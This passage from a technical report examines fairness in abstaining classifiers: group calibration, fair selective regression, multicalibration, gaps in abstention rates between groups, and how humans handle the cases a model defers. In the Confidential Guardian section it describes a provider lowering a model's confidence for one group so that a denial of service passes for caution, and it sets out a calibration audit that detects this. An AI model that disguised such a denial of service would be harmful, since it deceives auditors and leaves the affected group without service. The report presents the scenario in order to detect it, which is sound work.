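for any two groups a and b. If the features meet this condition, a suitable rescaling of the score makes it calibrated within every group, so that among people with a score of 0.8, 80 percent have the label 1 whichever group they belong to.

Suppose a model with such a score diagnoses 100 younger and 100 older patients, and its confidence takes only three values.

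| Confidence | Share right in both groups | Younger patients | Older patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 60% | 10 | 50 |
| 0.80 | 80% | 30 | 30 |
| 0.95 | 95% | 60 | 20 |

At full coverage, the model is right for 87 of the younger patients and 73 of the older ones. With a threshold of 0.75, it abstains on the patients at 0.60, and its accuracy rises to 90 percent for the younger patients and 86 percent for the older ones. With a threshold of 0.9, accuracy is 95 percent for both groups. Within each group, a stricter threshold now always removes the answers least likely to be right, so no group's accuracy can fall.

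Bu and colleagues proved this for any score that is calibrated by group (Theorem 2). The same holds for precision, the share of positive predictions that are right. Calibration by group also prevents a model from getting fewer than half of a group right, because with two labels the model always picks the more likely one within that group.

The guarantee doesn't extend to coverage. At the threshold of 0.9, the model answers for 60 of the younger patients but only 20 of the older ones.

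It also doesn't cover groups defined partly by the true label, such as those in the five-dataset experiments. Everyone in the group "patients with fluid but no chest tube" has fluid, so knowing that a patient is in this group reveals the diagnosis, and an imperfect score can't make that information redundant. Sufficiency can hold for all patients without a tube, but a model may become more accurate for them overall while still missing many who have fluid.

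To enforce the criterion, Bu and colleagues add a penalty to the usual training loss. In principle the penalty is the conditional mutual information I(Y; D | Φ(X)), which measures how much the group reveals about the label once the features are known. It is zero exactly when the features are sufficient. Because it is hard to compute for complex features, the researchers derived an upper bound that they could estimate as follows:

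1. For each group, they train a separate predictor that uses the shared features.
2. For each training example, they compare the probability that its own group's predictor gives to the true label with the probability from the predictor of a randomly drawn group.
3. They adjust the features to reduce both the usual loss and the average difference between the logarithms of these probabilities, then repeat the process.

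If the predictor for a patient's own group gives the correct diagnosis a probability of 0.9 and the other predictor gives it 0.6, the example adds log(0.9/0.6), or about 0.41, to the penalty. If the predictors agree, the example adds nothing. A single joint classifier makes the final predictions, so the method, like group DRO, needs group labels only in training.

The table compares the method with standard training and group DRO on four datasets. It shows accuracy averaged over all coverage levels and, in brackets, the average gap in precision between the two groups.

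| Dataset (groups) | Standard training | Group DRO | Sufficiency penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sex) | 93.1% (22.0 points) | 91.1% (11.6) | 88.7% (2.1) |
| CelebA (gender) | 85.2% (9.4) | 96.5% (1.8) | 97.5% (1.3) |
| CivilComments (mention of Christianity) | 88.8% (2.6) | 94.4% (1.3) | 94.3% (1.0) |
| CheXpert-device (support device) | 92.9% (6.4) | 93.3% (8.0) | 93.4% (3.1) |

The sufficiency penalty produced the smallest gap on every dataset. It reduced accuracy substantially only on Adult, a set of census records used to predict income. The researchers had deliberately made Adult extremely imbalanced by keeping only 50 examples with one label from one sex, so neither the 22-point gap nor the accuracy lost in closing it is typical of census data.

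On the chest X-rays, group DRO widened the precision gap, although Jones and colleagues had found that it helped the worst group on nearly the same task. The two studies measured different things. Low precision means too many false alarms, but a group in which everyone has fluid can't have false alarms. All its errors are missed diagnoses, which precision does not count. So the smaller precision gap under the sufficiency penalty does not show that the model missed fewer untreated patients.

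### When the prediction is a number

The same problem occurs in regression, where a model predicts a number, such as a patient's annual medical costs. Regression has no top label with a probability, so the model needs a separate estimate of its uncertainty. A common choice is the variance of the outcome among people with the same inputs. The model answers when this variance is low enough.

Shah, Bu and colleagues (2021), in *Selective Regression Under Fairness Criteria*, constructed an example to show how this estimate can mislead. The outcome is the sum of two inputs, X₁ and X₂, each between 0 and 1, plus random noise. For the 90 percent of people in the majority, the noise has a variance of 0.1X₁ + 0.15X₂, so it increases with X₂. For the minority, the variance is 0.1X₁ + 0.15(1 − X₂), so it decreases with X₂. A model that doesn't know anyone's group can estimate only the combined variance,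 which mostly reflects the majority. When X₁ is 0.5, the figures are:

| | Combined variance | True variance, majority | True variance, minority |
|---|---|---|---|
| X₂ = 0 | 0.065 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| X₂ = 1 | 0.185 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

With a cutoff of 0.1, the model answers when X₂ is 0 and abstains when it is 1. This is sensible for the majority but backwards for the minority, whose average squared error rises as coverage falls. The predictions are as good as they can be for both groups, so the problem comes entirely from the uncertainty estimate. If the model bases that estimate on X₁ alone, which affects both groups in the same way, the error falls in each group as coverage decreases, and the overall error is only slightly higher.

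Shah and colleagues propose a criterion, monotonic selective risk, which requires that a stricter cutoff never increase any group's average squared error. They prove that sufficient features guarantee this if the model predicts the mean outcome and uses the true variance as its uncertainty. A weaker condition is enough, that people with the same features have the same mean outcome and variance in every group. The rest of the distribution can differ because squared error depends only on the mean and variance.

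They tested two training methods. One adds a penalty like the one for sufficient classification to a network that predicts a mean and a variance, and it assumes that outcomes are normally distributed around the mean. The other doesn't need that assumption. It trains one network to predict the mean and another to predict the first network's squared errors, and it penalizes both for differences between groups.

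On a set of 1,000 medical insurance records, the standard version of the two-network method made larger errors for both women and men as it abstained more, but with the penalties, errors tended to fall for both. Averaged over all levels of coverage, the squared error for men, the smaller group, dropped by about 31 percent.

The results were more modest on a dataset for predicting violent crime in 1,994 US communities. The two groups were communities whose population was at least 20 percent Black and all the others. The standard models' errors already tended to fall in both groups. The penalties lowered the average error for the smaller group by 14 to 15 percent, but raised it for the larger group by about 12 percent with one method and 37 percent with the other. The smaller group's error was still several times as high as the larger group's. A third dataset, on premature infants who received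 intensive childcare, has only 139 records, and a fifth of them were set aside for testing, so the comparison of boys and girls is based on about 28 infants.

### Many overlapping groups

These experiments mostly compare two groups at a time, but a person can belong to several, such as women, people over 65 and rural residents. *Selective Omniprediction and Fair Abstention* (Casacuberta and Kanade, 2025) presents a method for building one classifier for any list of overlapping groups. The classifier is meant to make few errors overall while abstaining in each group only slightly more often than the best simple classifier for that group.

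The best classifier for each group is a pair of rules from a simple class, such as decision trees that reach an answer in at most three questions. One rule must produce no false positives, and the other no false negatives. The pair answers when its rules agree and abstains when they disagree. Among such pairs, the best is the one that abstains least often on that group.

The method starts with a predictor h(x) that estimates the probability of the label 1. The predictor is calibrated over the whole population and is also multiaccurate, which means that its average prediction is close to the average outcome in each of many specified parts of the population. This requires |E[g(x)(y − h(x))]| to be small for every part, where g(x) is 1 for people in that part and 0 for everyone else. There is one part for each combination of a group and a simple rule, such as "women over 65 for whom the rule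 outputs yes". The classifier answers "yes" if h(x) is at least 1 − ε, answers "no" if h(x) is at most ε, and abstains otherwise, where ε is a small number.

This works because the classifier also answers for nearly everyone the best pair answers for. Suppose the pair's cautious rule answers yes for some of the women over 65. The rule is never wrong when it answers yes, so all of these women have the label 1. By multiaccuracy, their average score under h must be close to 1. No score can exceed 1, so nearly all of them must have a score close to 1, and the classifier answers for them too. The same reasoning applies when the answer is no. Calibration ensures that at most about a fraction ε of the classifier's confident answers are wrong.

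The guarantee depends on several assumptions:

- There are only two labels, and the developers list the groups in advance. Membership must be something they can work out from the model's inputs.
- A learning procedure must be able to find any combination of rule and group in which the predictions are systematically off. The multiaccuracy error must be at most ε²/8, or 0.00125 when ε is 0.1.
- The best pair may not be much good. If no simple rule avoids false alarms or missed cases in some group except by always giving the same answer, the best pair abstains on the entire group. The classifier can then do so as well and still count as optimal.

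Small groups also get weaker protection, because ε measures errors and extra abstentions as shares of the whole population. If ε is 1 percent and a group makes up 5 percent of the population, the classifier could be wrong on up to 20 percent of the group and abstain on up to 20 percent more of it than the best pair does. For a group that makes up 1 percent of the population, both limits rise to 100 percent, so the guarantee provides no protection.

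Casacuberta and Kanade tested the approach on synthetic data with ten overlapping groups of about 400 cases each. In one run, the classifier abstained on scores between 0.2 and 0.8. It answered 91 to 98 percent of the cases in each group, with an average error of 10 to 13 percent. An established method that needed a separate model for each group had similar results. These results suggest the procedure is practical, but they don't show how well it works on real groups with missing or biased data.

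The "omniprediction" in the title refers to a related result about losses. Under Chow's simple rule, every abstention has the same loss. Suppose instead that a wrong diagnosis has a loss of 1, while abstaining has a loss of 0.3 for a patient who is ill and 0.1 for one who is well. If the probability of illness is p, the expected loss is 0.1 + 0.2p for abstaining, p for a diagnosis of "well" and 1 − p for a diagnosis of "ill". Abstaining therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is between 0.125 and 0.75. If abstaining had a loss of 0.1 for every patient, the range would be 0.1 to 0.9.

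A developer can change these costs and calculate the new range without retraining the model, and the result will be nearly as good as that of any rule in the chosen class. This requires multicalibration, a stronger property that requires predictions to be calibrated within each specified part of the population, not just right on average there. It is also harder to achieve, since known algorithms need on the order of 1/ε⁶ calls to the learning procedure, compared with 1/ε² for a calibrated and multiaccurate predictor.

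### Labels, scores and data

| Method | Group information | Data needed in each group | What the confidence score must do | What the theory guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | A label for each training example | Enough to measure the group's loss | No specific requirement | Nothing about abstention |
| Sufficiency penalty | A label for each training example | Enough to train a predictor for the group | Be calibrated within each group | Accuracy and precision never fall as coverage decreases |
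| Fair selective regression | A label for each training example | Enough to estimate means and variances | Give the right variance within each group | Squared error never rises as coverage decreases |
| Selective classification for many groups | Groups that the developers can identify from the inputs | More for smaller groups | Be calibrated overall and multiaccurate | Nearly the lowest abstention rate in each listed group |

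The guarantees apply to a score that meets the condition in the table, and training with a penalty only brings a model closer to meeting that condition. Meeting the conditions also doesn't make a score useful. If 70 percent of a group have the label 1 and the model gives every member a score of 0.7, the score is calibrated, but no threshold can separate the right answers from the wrong ones. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) treats poor ranking like this as a source of error separate from label noise, a model that is too simple, too little data, and changes after deployment. Better calibration may leave the ranking unchanged, as it did in Grimbly's tests on African languages.

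Data are the hardest requirement to meet, since the groups that most need help are often the smallest. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) notes that multicalibration requires predictions to agree with outcomes only within sufficiently large groups, and that developers must check whether their calibration data still represent the people who will use the model. To guarantee an error of at most ε across many groups and many kinds of loss, earlier methods needed a number of examples proportional to about 1/ε³, or 1/ε² if the predictor could make random choices. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) showed that predictors without randomness can also achieve the 1/ε² rate. Halving the error then takes about four times as much data instead of eight, and people with identical inputs still get identical predictions.

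*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) argues that abstaining on low confidence penalizes small groups, because an estimate based on few people is always uncertain. When confidence is low, its method uses the broader groups that a small group belongs to, and abstains only when the evidence rules out every consistent prediction. Small groups then get more answers, but the answers will be good only if the small group resembles the broader one. In the example by Shah and colleagues, the minority's uncertainty followed the opposite pattern from the majority's, and relying on the combined data caused the harm.

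Small groups are also hard to test. Sahoo and colleagues report a group's error rate only if the model has answered at least 25 of its images, and they give a 95 percent interval for each rate. If a model makes 2 errors in 25 answers, its observed error rate is 8 percent, but the interval runs from about 2 to 25 percent. Stricter thresholds make the problem worse because each abstention leaves one fewer answer to check.

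## How do abstention rates differ between groups, and what does equalising them achieve?

Abstention rates can differ widely between groups even when a confidence score means the same thing in every group, as they did for the younger and older patients in the earlier example. Such a gap may be a sensible response to difficult cases, or it may come from a shortage of training data or from confidence that is too low for one group. The abstention rate alone isn't enough to identify the cause, and the remedy depends on the cause.

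### Three causes of a higher abstention rate

Some cases are hard because the recorded information doesn't settle the label. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* gives the example of 100 people with identical records, 51 with one label and 49 with the other. Whichever label the model gives them all, it will be wrong about roughly half, and data on more such people would only confirm this. The remedy, if there is one, is to record something new that tells them apart.

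Now suppose there are only six such people and three have the label. The best estimate is again 50 percent, but it is much less certain, with a standard deviation of 0.18 instead of 0.05. More examples could move the estimate well away from 50 percent, and an answer would then be justified. Shortages like this affect minorities more. In the Adult census data, 37 percent of non-white people belong to sets of 25 or fewer identical records, compared with 9 percent of white people. Scarce data don't always lead to more abstention, though. The skin-lesion models described earlier were less uncertain about darker skin, even though their training data included almost no malignant lesions on it.

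A model may also be right about a group more often than its confidence suggests. If it reports 70 percent confidence on cases that it gets right 92 percent of the time, an 80 percent confidence threshold makes it withhold answers that are accurate enough to give. This is usually the easiest cause to correct, because a developer with enough labelled examples from the group can rescale the confidence score without retraining the model.

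*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) compared 117 chest X-ray models, using the same threshold for all patients to separate "finding" from "no finding". False positive rates differed significantly by race in all 117 models, but the ability to rank ill patients above healthy ones differed significantly in only 40. In many of the models, the problem may therefore be where each group's scores lie relative to the threshold. A shared abstention threshold can have the same problem.

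Developers can correct some of the calibration error within groups. *Intersectional and Marginal Debiasing in Prediction Models for Emergency Admissions* adjusted models for groups defined by race, ethnicity and sex together. The error fell by 22 percent in one set of patients and 28 percent in another, and the models remained as good at ranking patients. Whether such a correction raises or lowers a group's abstention rate depends on whether the model's confidence for that group was too high or too low.

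| Cause | How to detect it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Harder cases | Accuracy is as low as the confidence, and more examples of the same kind don't raise it | Record more informative data |
| Too little data | Accuracy improves as developers add examples from the group | Collect more examples from the group |
| Wrongly low confidence | Accuracy is higher than the confidence | Recalibrate the score within the group |

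To tell the first two causes apart, a developer can train the model on a quarter, half and all of the group's data and check whether its accuracy is still rising. Several causes can be present at once.

### Measured gaps

Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing When to Defer*, measured abstention rates for models that predict whether a pupil will answer the next mathematics question correctly. The data came from Eedi, an online learning platform. The researchers tested three models on about 149,000 answers from 1,493 pupils who were not in the training data. They measured uncertainty with Monte Carlo dropout and had each model abstain on the 20 percent of its predictions that varied most between runs. Accuracy rose from about 72 percent by 2.3 to 3.0 percentage points.

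| Pupils | Abstention rate across the three models |
|---|---|
| Female, male and unspecified gender | 19–22% |
| Four quarters of pupils, by ability | 16–23% |
| Years 5 to 8 | 15–18% |
| Years 9 to 11 | 22–29% |

Mitton and colleagues attribute the age gap to older pupils facing harder questions, so they do not consider it unfair. This is plausible, but their other results give it little support. In a linear analysis, question difficulty explained only 0.4 to 1.5 percent of the variation in the part of the models' uncertainty that comes from limited knowledge. Total uncertainty was lower on harder questions, because the models could confidently predict that the pupil would fail.

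A rough calculation shows that the link between difficulty and uncertainty is too weak to explain the whole gap in abstention rates. Suppose uncertainty is normally distributed and the models abstain on 16 percent of predictions for younger pupils and 25 percent for older ones. Average uncertainty must then be about 0.3 standard deviations higher for the older pupils. If difficulty explains 1 percent of the variation in uncertainty, the correlation between them is 0.1, so the older pupils' questions would have to be about 3 standard deviations harder on average, but the averages of two equal-sized groups can't differ by more than 2.

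This doesn't rule out the explanation, because the relationship may not be linear. A more flexible analysis that combined difficulty with ability and other features explained 10 to 23 percent of the variation. A direct test would compare abstention rates for younger and older pupils on equally difficult questions, and check how often the withheld predictions were right in each age group. Without that test, we can't rule out that the gap comes from a shortage of data on older pupils or from confidence that is wrongly low for them.

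A low abstention rate isn't always an advantage. In this study, the weakest quarter of pupils had the lowest rate, 16 to 17 percent, which Mitton and colleagues count as a sign of fairness. But they also note that the models tend to be highly confident when predicting failure on difficult questions, and warn that these predictions could harm pupils.

In medicine, some of the clearest gaps in abstention rates are between types of case. *Convolutional, State-Space and Transformer Liver-Tumor Segmentation Models Trained on Hepatocellular Carcinoma* tested models that outline liver tumours on scans. When one model deferred the 30 percent of scans on which it was least confident, the average overlap between its outlines and the true ones rose from 0.37 to 0.52, on a scale from 0 to 1. The tumours in the 35 deferred scans had a median volume of only 1.9 millilitres, and the model had found no tumour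 in 22 of these scans.

The low confidence was mostly justified here. Ranking the scans by the model's confidence worked almost as well as a ranking based on the true outlines would have. This suggests that small tumours are harder for the model, but it doesn't establish whether more training examples would help.

*Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* reports that accuracy rose from 68 to 85 percent when a model answered only the most certain quarter of gastrointestinal cases. Its figures imply that the model answered a little over a quarter of the normal cases and a little over a fifth of the abnormal ones. The model's answers were right for about 98.5 percent of those normal cases but only 61 percent of those abnormal ones. For patients with an abnormality, inaccurate answers were thus a larger problem than the slightly lower chance of getting an answer.

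### Equal coverage in the two-group example

A developer can remove a gap in coverage by giving each group its own threshold. In the earlier example of 100,000 cases, with a shared threshold of 1, the model answered 69.8 percent of group A's cases but only 33.2 percent of group B's. Lowering group B's threshold to about 0.4 raises its coverage to 69.8 percent. Of group B's margins, 25.8 percent are above 0.4 (correct answers) and 44.0 percent are below −0.4 (wrong answers), so its accuracy is 0.258 / (0.258 + 0.440), or 36.9 percent.

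| | Threshold | Coverage | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 1 | 69.8% | 62,232 | 559 | 99.1% |
| Group B, no abstention | 0 | 100% | 4,013 | 5,987 | 40.1% |
| Group B, same threshold as A | 1 | 33.2% | 1,057 | 2,266 | 31.8% |
| Group B, same coverage as A | 0.4 | 69.8% | 2,578 | 4,404 | 36.9% |

Compared with the shared threshold, equal coverage gives group B 1,521 more right answers and 2,138 more wrong ones. Group B's accuracy improves but is still below the 40.1 percent it had without abstention. An auditor who looked only at coverage would find no difference between the groups, although 63 percent of group B's answers are wrong, compared with less than 1 percent of group A's. No threshold can solve this, because group B's more confident predictions are wrong more often.

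An alternative is to equalise across groups the share of right predictions that the model keeps (the true positive rate) and the share of wrong ones that it keeps (the false positive rate). Jones and colleagues proved that the group-agnostic reference meets this fairness criterion, which is called equalised odds.

This criterion usually conflicts with equal coverage. If a model's full-coverage accuracy in a group is a, and it keeps a share r of its right predictions and a share w of its wrong ones, the group's coverage is ar + (1 − a)w. When r and w are the same in both groups, the difference in coverage is

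(a_A − a_B)(r − w).

The difference in abstention rates is zero only if the model is equally accurate for both groups or if r equals w. If r equals w, the model keeps wrong predictions at the same rate as right ones, so its abstention is no better than abstaining at random. The formula explains why, in the two-group example, the reference answered 69 percent of cases for group A but 43 percent for group B. A developer who wants useful abstention to meet both criteria must first make the model equally accurate for both groups when it answers every case.

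### Methods that control each group's rate

The method in *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) lets a developer choose the coverage of each group. It then minimizes the error rate among the answers while keeping to that coverage and satisfying demographic parity, which requires the same share of positive answers in every group. The solution gives each group its own cutoff for a positive answer and its own range of scores on which to abstain.

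The method can be added to any existing classifier and uses unlabelled data to set these ranges. With enough data from each group, it comes close to the chosen coverage and to demographic parity, however bad the original classifier is. Neither requirement depends on the true labels, so meeting both is not evidence of accuracy.

Schreuder and Chzhen tested abstention rates from 1 to 20 percent, the same for women and men. On the Adult data, moderately low rates were enough to achieve parity while matching or exceeding the original classifier's accuracy in both groups. On a set of German credit records, 1 percent was enough, although with about 200 test records this is only two people. They also suggest setting a higher abstention rate for a disadvantaged group so that humans review more of its cases. They warn that the method assumes someone will handle those cases accurately and fairly.

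Yin, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Fair Classifiers That Abstain Without Harm*, add the protection that group B lacks under equal coverage. Their method minimizes the overall error rate under three conditions:

- The model may abstain on no more than a chosen share of each group.
- The difference between groups on a chosen fairness measure must stay below a limit.
- The error rate among the answers must not exceed the group's original error rate, unless the developer allows some slack.

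The last condition would require an accuracy of at least 40.1 percent for group B, which the equal-coverage solution doesn't reach. The method can also reverse some of the classifier's predictions to make the conditions easier to satisfy.

Fair outcomes can require unequal abstention. Suppose the share of qualified applicants is 30 percentage points higher in one group than in the other, the original classifier misclassifies 10 percent of each group, and the developer allows a 5-point difference in acceptance rates. Yin and colleagues show that the model must be able to abstain on at least 5.6 percent of the more qualified group, while the other group needs no abstention. They also considered limiting how much abstention rates can differ between groups for people with the same true label. This limit raises the overall error rate because it leaves fewer ways to meet the other conditions.

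The guarantee against harm is exact only for the training data, because the optimisation needs the true labels. For new people, the method uses two further models that imitate its decisions to abstain or reverse a prediction. They reproduced 76 to 98 percent of those decisions in training, and in a few tests a group's accuracy fell slightly.

The two methods also calculate acceptance rates differently. Suppose a lender's model accepts 30 of 100 applicants and then abstains on 10 of the 70 it would have rejected. Schreuder and Chzhen divide by the 90 applicants who got an answer, so the acceptance rate rises from 30 to 33 percent. Yin and colleagues divide by all 100, so the rate stays at 30 percent. Their measure is better for judging what applicants receive from the model, because the model has accepted nobody new.

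Another approach is to choose which predictions to withhold, without setting an abstention rate for each group. In *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025) first tested ordinary abstention on income predictions, with 80 percent coverage. The share of high earners wrongly predicted to have a low income fell for white men but rose for the other groups. The largest gap, between white men and Black women, reached 40 percentage points.

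Their own method looks for patterns in which a group gets worse predictions than similar people outside it. For each affected person, it then finds the ten most similar people in a favoured group, such as white men, and the ten most similar people outside that group. If the ten in the favoured group have much better outcomes, the method treats the prediction as unfair. It withholds the prediction if the model is confident and reverses it if the model is unsure. This halved the largest gap to about 20 points. With one type of classifier, accuracy was 80 percent, compared with 83 percent for ordinary abstention and 78 percent for none. The improvement was smaller on a second dataset, about reoffending.

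The benchmark *FairlyUncertain* (2024) found that ordinary abstention lowers the overall error rate but does not make predictions more balanced between groups. In one of its comparisons, methods that did not abstain did best on five of six fairness measures.

### Abstaining only when the evidence rules out both labels

The Bayesian method in *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* changes the reason for abstaining. It requires people with identical records to get the same label, and it works in three steps:

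1. It sorts people into sets with identical records and counts how many in each set have the label.
2. It calculates which counts would be plausible in another sample of the same size from the same population.
3. It checks whether "everyone has the label" and "nobody has the label" are among the plausible counts.

If only one of them is plausible, the method gives everyone in the set that answer. If both are, as with the six people above, it turns to the broader groups. It abstains only if neither is plausible, as with the 100 people. It therefore still abstains when the data clearly establish ambiguity, but no longer because data are scarce.

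*Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* reports abstention on 50.4 percent of people in the Adult data, 9.6 percent in the COMPAS data on reoffending and 11.3 percent in a set of bank marketing records. In one COMPAS set, three standard models predicted that none of the 126 men with the same recorded history would reoffend within two years, but 45 percent did.

In the Adult data, the 22,798 people on whom the method abstains belong to only 63 sets, averaging about 360 people each. White people are more concentrated in large sets, so the method may well abstain on them more often than on non-white people. That would reverse the usual pattern, but the published accuracy figures by race and sex leave out everyone on whom the method abstains, so they don't show whether this happens.

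The test is also stricter than many uses require. If 900 of 1,000 people with identical records have the label, the evidence rules out both that everyone with that record has it and that nobody does, so the method abstains. An ordinary classifier would label them all positive and be right 90 percent of the time. This may partly explain why the method abstains on half of the Adult data.

When the method answered, its accuracy on COMPAS was 77.6 percent, compared with 68.7 percent for the best standard model. But the method had used the labels of everyone it was tested on, while the standard models had used about 80 percent of those labels. The comparison therefore doesn't show how accurate the method would be for new people.

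### How a calibration check exposes needless abstention

A provider could also lower a model's confidence for a chosen group on purpose, so that a denial of service looks like caution. Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential Guardian*, designed an audit that can detect needlessly low confidence whatever its cause. The auditor needs a reference dataset with known labels and has the model predict every case in it, including those on which it would normally abstain. The auditor then sorts the predictions into bands by confidence and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average difference, weighted by the number of cases in each band:

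ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|,

where n_m is the number of cases in band m and N is the total.

An average can hide a problem that affects few people. In a test on loan data, Rabanser and colleagues used a model whose confidence was needlessly low for about 2 percent of applicants. Its overall accuracy was 91.8 percent, almost the same as before its confidence was lowered, so checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem. The expected calibration error was only 2.9 percent, but confidence and accuracy differed by 11.4 points in the affected band. The audit therefore checks every band against a limit.

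Even a single confidence band can include groups with different problems. Suppose a model is 70 percent confident in each of 1,000 cases and abstains on all of them because its threshold is 80 percent.

| | Cases | Confidence | Right if the model had to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger group | 900 | 70% | 630 (70%) |
| Smaller group | 100 | 70% | 92 (92%) |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 70% | 722 (72.2%) |

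The model abstained on every case in both groups, and the combined figures look well calibrated. Only checking each group separately shows that it abstained unnecessarily on the smaller group.

Companies may not want to show an auditor their model, so Rabanser and colleagues use a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique for proving a statement without revealing the information behind it. The provider proves that the confidence scores come from the committed model and that every band is within the limit. The proof took less than half a second per record for the loan model, but the researchers estimate that it would take more than five minutes per image for a model that judges age from faces.

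The audit works only if the reference dataset includes enough people from the affected group. Detection became less reliable as Rabanser and colleagues removed such people from the data. A poor result doesn't prove intent, since models are often miscalibrated by accident, and they recommend treating it as a reason to investigate further. A model can also pass the audit and still serve a group poorly, because more training data might make even a well-calibrated model far more accurate.

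## What happens to people whose cases the model declines?

Suppose a woman who moved to Britain two years ago applies to a bank for a loan. Her credit history is short, and the bank's model estimates a 62 percent probability that she will repay. The bank's threshold is 76 percent, so the model abstains and a loan officer reads her file without a prediction. She waits nine days for a decision. An applicant with a long credit history gets a decision the same day from an officer who can see the model's prediction.

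In *Unequal Uncertainty*, Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) call this a two-track process. They measure uncertainty with Shannon entropy, H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 0 when the model is certain and 1 when it gives both labels a probability of one half. With two labels, a limit on entropy is equivalent to a confidence threshold. A limit of 0.8 corresponds to a confidence of about 76 percent, and the woman's 62 percent has an entropy of 0.96, which is above that limit. If more of a group's predictions are uncertain, perhaps because the bank has less data on it, more of its members wait longer and depend on which officer reviews their file.

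Waiting for a loan officer to review the case may be worthwhile if the officer decides well. The German research institute HIIG argues that human judgement is indispensable in lending, particularly in ambiguous cases. Whether review helps a given group depends on how accurately officers decide that group's cases when the model leaves them to a human.

### When the second decision is good enough

Suppose the 100 cases in the earlier photograph example were loan applications. The model abstained on 20 applications from group A and would have been right on 12 of them. It abstained on 10 from group B and would have been right on 5. Suppose also that loan officers are right on 90 percent of the withheld cases from group A and 40 percent of those from group B.

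| | Right if the model decides everything | Right if officers decide the withheld cases |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | 68 of 80 (85%) | 56 + 18 = 74 of 80 (92.5%) |
| Group B | 12 of 20 (60%) | 7 + 4 = 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Everyone | 80 of 100 (80%) | 74 + 11 = 85 of 100 (85%) |

Deferral raises overall accuracy by 5 points but lowers group B's by 5. If the model answers a share c of a group's cases with accuracy a, and officers are right on a share h of the rest, the group's final accuracy is ca + (1 − c)h. Deferral lowers a group's accuracy if h is below the model's accuracy on the cases it withheld, which here is 60 percent for group A and 50 percent for group B.

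The bank can't estimate h from its officers' general record, because the withheld cases are unusually hard. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) had people and a model look for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. Volunteers had been right about 96 percent of the time across the whole collection. When 198 other people looked at photographs on which the model deferred, they were right only 58 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50 percent. The researchers had chosen these photographs so that the model was right on exactly half, which probably made them somewhat harder than typical deferred photographs, but the drop is still very large.

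Madras and colleagues proposed taking the human's errors into account when training the model. Their method, learning to defer, minimizes

Σ [(1 − sᵢ) × (model's loss on case i) + sᵢ × (human's loss on case i)],

where sᵢ is 1 if the model defers case i and 0 if it answers. Suppose the model has a 35 percent chance of error on two applications. If the officer's chance of error is 20 percent on the first and 45 percent on the second, the model should defer the first and answer the second. An ordinary threshold would treat them alike. It follows that if officers are biased against a group, a less biased model should send them fewer of that group's cases, so abstention rates should differ between groups on purpose.

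One test used the COMPAS records on reoffending, with a second neural network standing in for the human. The researchers gave this network one fact the model lacked, whether the defendant had gone on to reoffend violently, then reversed 30 percent of its predictions for defendants of below-average age. The model learned to defer fewer of the younger defendants' cases and more of the older ones'. The best combinations were more accurate than either the model or the simulated human alone, without reducing accuracy for the least accurate subgroup.

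These results show that the method can adapt to a known weakness. But the extra fact revealed the right answer for everyone who had reoffended violently, and few loan officers have information that useful. Unlike real people, the simulated human also made the same decisions regardless of what the model did.

### Judges and bankers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) is the largest study in this report of how professionals depart from an algorithm. It studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city, though Sargeant and colleagues cite it as evidence about lenders. For each defendant, the judges received a report with risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. In 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020, they overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of those to detain.

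Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, the algorithm releases the 80 percent it ranks as safest. The better decision-maker is the one whose released defendants less often miss court or get arrested again. Nobody observes what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court's rota assigned judges to cases almost at random, so the researchers could use differences between lenient and strict judges to estimate the missing outcomes.

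On average, the overrides increased misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent would have done at least as well by choosing at random which recommendations to override. The other 10 percent, about six people, beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were much less likely than the others to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, while the less skilled judges gave far more weight to demographic factors such as race. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in court, notes that 62 judges is a small sample and treats the explanation of the difference as suggestive.

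These judges had seen the recommendations they overrode, so the study doesn't measure how well they would have decided without them. It is better evidence about showing people an uncertain prediction than about withholding it. It still weakens the assumption that professionals will usually make good use of the extra information they have.

Judges may also override a tool's recommendations more often for some groups than for others. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) reports that a bail tool in Kentucky increased racial disparities in release because judges ignored lenient recommendations more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. It also reports that a sentencing tool in Virginia would have lengthened sentences for young people, but judges avoided some of that harm by departing from its recommendations.

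Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* uses a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation changes the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge may expect less blame for a release that goes wrong if the algorithm recommended it. If loan officers think the same way, hiding the woman's 62 percent prediction from them lowers her chance of getting a loan, since the prediction was in her favour.

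The closest evidence on lenders is an experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. In it, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between pairs of real applicants, who had earlier played a game about repaying a loan or done a series of sums. A third of the professionals had no AI, a third had a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality, and a third had a "fair" AI that did not.

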